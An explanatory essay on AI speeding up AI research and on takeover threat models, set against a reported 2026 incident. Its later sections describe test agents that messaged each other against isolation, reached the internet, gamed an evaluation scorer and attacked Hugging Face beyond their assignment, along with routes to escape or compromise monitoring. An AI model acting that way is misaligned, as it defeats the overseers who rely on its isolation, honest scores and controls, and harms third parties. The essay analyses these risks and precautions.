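An unplanned move in August gives some idea of how scarce computing power was. After signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI moved work on it to more secure systems. The following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of that fall. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run. This doesn't show that those experiments were valuable, since few companies would leave expensive chips idle.

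Anthropic uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop) to measure how much of its research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work.

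If Claude finished its 26 per cent share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a research speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also speeds up the tasks it shares with people, or lower, because people have to check its work. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard way to measure this and that using AI systems to judge AI work is risky.

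By June, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also considered whether energy and chip shortages might slow progress, but thought a stall unlikely because its measurements showed no sign of one.

Staff opinions are a poor substitute for measurements. METR (2026) concluded that a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. It also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

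### When AI progress would sustain itself

Full automation may not keep progress accelerating either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. A fully automated laboratory still slows down if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find.

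They calculate how strong the feedback would have to be from three quantities:

r × u × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage gain in the efficiency of training methods for each 1 per cent of extra research effort. They set it at about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The number c measures how much models improve when training becomes more efficient. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, multiplying a small proportional gain in efficiency by about 6.5 gives the gain in points, so a 15 per cent gain (0.15) adds about one point.

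The remaining quantity, u, is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. Since r is 1 and c is 6.5, u has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. At exactly that level, a one-point gain raises research effort by 15 per cent, which makes training about 15 per cent more efficient, enough to produce another one-point gain.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scored 16 points lower. They assumed AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic engineers later said Claude made them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining itself, though they think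 the feedback is getting stronger.

The margin is unreliable because r is very uncertain. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only training on text prediction, and the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold for all of model development. If the tenfold figure is used and nothing else changes, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether the threshold has been crossed, although the lower, more believable productivity figures suggest that it hasn't.

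### Whether better judgement saves computing power

Cunningham and colleagues list five limits that could weaken the feedback: human labour, data, and the computing power needed for experiments, for training models and for running AI researchers. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments.

Suppose a company has enough computing power for 1,000 test runs a month and one idea in a hundred works, so it finds ten improvements a month. With a hundred times as many ideas of the same quality, it would still find ten, because it could test only 1,000. If its researchers chose better, so that one tested idea in twenty worked, it would find 50. When computing power is the limit, better judgement about which ideas to test helps, while extra copies of an AI that only generate more ideas don't. Extra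 copies can still help indirectly, for example by finding ways to run each test with less computing power.

Models may be gaining that kind of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. But nobody has a good estimate of how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt, which used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing and was inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the computing power.

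Even well-chosen small experiments may miss improvements that only work in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the training methods and T is the computing power used in training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. In that case, no amount of automated research could keep improving a model without more chips. However, researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they expected to have ever larger machines. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for methods that suit smaller ones.

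Data could also be a limit, but the evidence conflicts. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most apparent progress in training methods is really progress in data, and another that most progress in training methods lets models learn more from existing data. AI systems may be able to help by creating new training problems, which is easiest where a program can check the answers. Progress could then accelerate in programming and mathematics while other abilities improve much more slowly.

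The supply of chips can grow, because companies earn more money from better models and can spend it on more computing power. This is slower than improving software, and it depends on people outside the companies. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

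## How an AI that reasons no better than a person could be dangerous

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a developer could run many copies of a human-level system on the computers used to train it. The copies could work without rest, earn money to rent more machines, and research ways to run more copies on the same machines. If they shared an aim that conflicted with people's interests, and could keep enough machines running when people tried to switch them off, they could outnumber and outspend everyone who opposed them.

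### How many copies

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies comes from two round numbers. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The same computing could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. Both numbers are adapted guesses from Cotra's report. The running cost is a tenth of her central estimate, and the training cost is ten times the computing she expected developers to have in 2036. If both were wrong by a factor of ten in the unfavourable direction, the result would be about 3 million copies for a year.

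We can check this roughly using today's models. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, whatever the model's size, so training on ten trillion tokens takes about as much computing as writing 30 trillion. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training now use at least as much again, which brings the total to about 60 trillion. A copy writing 100 tokens (about 75 words) a minute nonstop would produce about 53 million tokens a year, so the same computing could run about 1.1 million copies for a year. Together, they would work as many hours as 5 million people.

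The estimate of a million copies is less than half a per cent of Karnofsky's figure. It could be too high, because chips usually work less efficiently when running a model to generate text than when training one, or too low, because large developers own many more chips than one training run needs. Karnofsky's conclusion concerns a population "in the same ballpark" as humanity's, and a million copies would have to double about eight times to reach his estimate. With today's ratio of training compute to running compute, then, his argument depends much more on how fast the copies could multiply.

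### Whether people could switch them off

Karnofsky thinks it would be hard to turn off the servers once AI systems did much of the economy's work, and perhaps controlled robots and weapons. The systems could also use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent machines for them. Competition between AI companies wouldn't help if the companies' systems sided with each other against people. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have them too and still begin suddenly.

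Running only a few copies might not be safe either. Karnofsky, citing the researcher Carl Shulman, warns that if powerful computers were easy to rent, one system that escaped could copy itself onto them.

A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* objects that a vast number of fast, perfectly coordinated copies is already a superintelligence, so the argument isn't about human-level AI. That is fair as a matter of definition, but a developer who tested only how well one copy reasons would see a human-level score and miss the danger. The argument's more serious gap is coordination, since Karnofsky assumes rather than shows that the copies would share an aim.

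### When events outrun people

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* describes a danger that could arise even if AI systems don't share an aim. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If AI makes events move fast enough, people will have almost no part in deciding what happens, and a future that nobody controls will probably be bad. The page compares this with a car's stopping distance, since even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press the pedal.

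Suppose an intruder in a computer network starts with one machine and doubles the number it controls every four hours. If the defenders take eight hours to respond, it will have four machines by then. If it doubles every half hour instead, it will have more than 65,000, provided the network is that large. Defenders who could respond in two hours would limit the faster intruder to 16 machines.

AI Impacts includes several kinds of speed in the argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, and new AI systems, new weapons and social changes may arrive faster than before. Only the first kind is about how quickly one system thinks. The others could result just as well from more copies of a system or from better reasoning.

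The page also lists objections, including that AI may not accelerate progress more than other technologies have, and that it is unclear how much civilisation's survival has depended on deliberate steering. The objection most relevant to computer attacks is that AI speeds up defence too. Physical limits also weaken the argument outside computer networks. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster can't make a drone fly a hundred times faster, because that would take 10,000 times the kinetic energy.

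### The view that better reasoning is the decisive danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose to a mind that predicts and plans much better than they do. They don't think anyone can say in advance how it would win, just as a weak chess player can't predict the moves a champion will use to beat them. On this view, the main danger is that such a mind would find methods its opponents had never considered, which counting copies doesn't measure.

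Soares and Yudkowsky don't regard human-level AI as safe. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* quotes Soares as saying that an AI might master a technology such as nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it could improve itself. It also reports Yudkowsky's view that computer copies of human geniuses would "very likely" get far enough by experimenting on themselves to set off runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky therefore sees many fast copies as dangerous partly because they could produce better reasoning, while Karnofsky thinks they could defeat humanity without it.

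Understanding AI quotes Yudkowsky calling the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing it to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 15 per cent. He evidently thinks AI is similarly close to being dangerous.

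Before this proof, the hypothesis appeared in a scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where an AI asked to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. The real proof required nothing like that, and it is evidence only about Claude's ability, not about what Claude would do to reach a goal.

Understanding AI replies that skill in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. Breaking into computers resembles mathematics in that an attempt usually works or fails within minutes. But in a long conflict with people, an AI would have few chances to practise, and a failed attempt would alert its opponents. The proof is therefore stronger evidence that an AI could carry out cyberattacks than that it could outmanoeuvre governments.

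### Capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that an AI's capability does not by itself give it control. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. A system's power depends largely on what people connect it to and allow it to do, so people can limit that power even as the system becomes more capable. They expect hospitals, banks and other organisations to adopt AI slowly for high-consequence tasks, because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence.

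They also doubt that people are as outmatched as comparing one person with one AI suggests, because people already work with computers and in institutions, and can use AI to strengthen both. For example, defenders can use a program that finds software flaws to fix them before an attack. Many of the controls they recommend, such as narrow permissions, audits and automatic cut-offs, don't depend on the AI having good aims.

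Critics answer that the least careful adopters matter more than the average one. In July 2025, xAI changed its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. xAI withdrew the chatbot briefly, and when it returned, people went on asking it factual questions. The episode was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a large company may release a system without the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their argument is strongest where an organisation is the one harmed by its mistakes.

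### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a system has to break into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

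Most of the tasks the agents discussed may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

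#### What numbers added

METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own attempts, so that others could learn from the results. A lone agent can't do this, because no other agent would be left to use what it learned. One agent also coordinated much of the earlier research and gave out about a tenth of all assignments.

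However, the agents duplicated work, sometimes obstructed each other, and never found a general way to defeat the scorer. METR adds that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Many agents also held the false belief about the scorer. It was hard to test because submitting an answer ended an agent's run, but hundreds more agents didn't correct it.

The incident gives some support to the assumption about a common aim. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they had different tasks. Yet when the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board soon joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. But they shared the narrow aim of passing a test, and the agents METR examined were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

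#### What speed added

SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who considers the underlying tactics ordinary but the coordination and speed new. The agents went from one compromised component to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

People were slow to respond, but not mainly because they lacked reaction time.

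| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | communicate and reach the internet without permission | a team at OpenAI observes both |
| 4–8 July | overload a shared service | OpenAI repairs and rebuilds it, then resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack and cuts off access |
| 13–19 July | attack OpenAI's own research network | an alert on 19 July leads OpenAI to investigate |
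| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Six weeks is plenty of time for people to respond, so the delay happened because people failed to understand and communicate what they had seen. Speed mattered more over the weekend of the attack.

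AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These results support the objection that AI speeds up defence as well as attack, but only for defenders who have the tools running before an attack.

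#### What reasoning quality added

An internal OpenAI model ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale and the internal one as highly persistent, so the internal model may have stood out for how rarely it gave up rather than for how well it reasoned. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, which takes expert skill, but human experts find such flaws too. The attack therefore shows that AI systems can do real damage without reasoning better than people, but not that they could defeat a society.

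One of the investigators thinks it came closer than that suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes in a personal capacity that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then compromise the company's monitoring, draw in newer models, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work.

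The first of these steps has the most evidence, because the agents did gain administrative access to an OpenAI research cluster. The later steps require agents to stay hidden for a long time, which these agents hardly tried to do. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* warns against inflated claims and attributes the incident to poor governance. That explanation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary controls can contain capable systems. But it also gives a reason to doubt their confidence that institutions will apply those controls, since a leading AI company didn't.

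### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs more controlled tests. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

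A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos version also finished a second simulation in three of ten attempts. No model had finished that one before.

Both better reasoning and more thinking helped. Models got further as AISI let them use more tokens, up to its limit of 100 million per attempt, but weaker models stopped earlier under the same limit. In July, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell short of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

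Small differences in reliability have a large effect over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 per cent of them to finish three times in ten, and at 98.4 per cent to finish six times in ten. Running extra copies can make up for a gap of this size. In three independent attempts, the earlier version of Mythos Preview would succeed at least once about 66 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the newer version would in one attempt. Each version made only ten attempts, so the difference between them could also be luck.

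That substitution works because the simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalize a model for triggering an alert. On a defended network, the first failed copy might warn the defenders about all the others. Better reasoning would then matter more, because an attacker would need to succeed quietly and in few attempts. AISI says its results can't show whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

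A later test suggests that strong defences still limit what AI can attack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Astra succeeded at every network attack task, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52 per cent for avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51, and didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. This limit may not last. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models have since exceeded that trend.

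### Which precautions follow

Each view makes a different precaution most urgent.

| Main source of danger | Precautions it favours most |
|---|---|
| Many copies | protect the model's parameters from theft, limit how many agents run unsupervised, and keep agents from communicating without permission |
| Speed | use automatic monitoring and cut-offs, and require a delay before actions that people can't undo |
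| Better reasoning | stop developing more capable systems until people know how to control them |
| Weak institutions and defences | fix software flaws, restrict permissions, audit companies and report incidents |

If copies of one model are the danger, a different model would be a better monitor than another copy, with people to investigate its alerts. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their mistakes. It might also help them, as the agents' readiness to help each other in July suggests.

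The sharpest disagreement is over whether to restrict AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt because they think no safeguards would work against a much better reasoner. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, and argue that restricting AI to a few organisations would leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. OpenAI's position after the attack is between these two. It wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do, and says it will slow capability growth when the safeguards can't keep up.

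They also differ on who should have capable models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download. This is a reason to give defenders wide access. But once a model's parameters are public, its developer can't limit how many copies people run or what they use them for. Giving verified defenders access to less restricted models would partly address both concerns.

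All these views support secure isolation, independent monitoring and a tested way to shut agents down, although Yudkowsky and Soares would consider such measures far from sufficient. None of them justifies continuing a test after agents that should be isolated start messaging each other. OpenAI had evidence of such messages in May, when it could have stopped the agents without faster reactions or a way to control a superintelligence.
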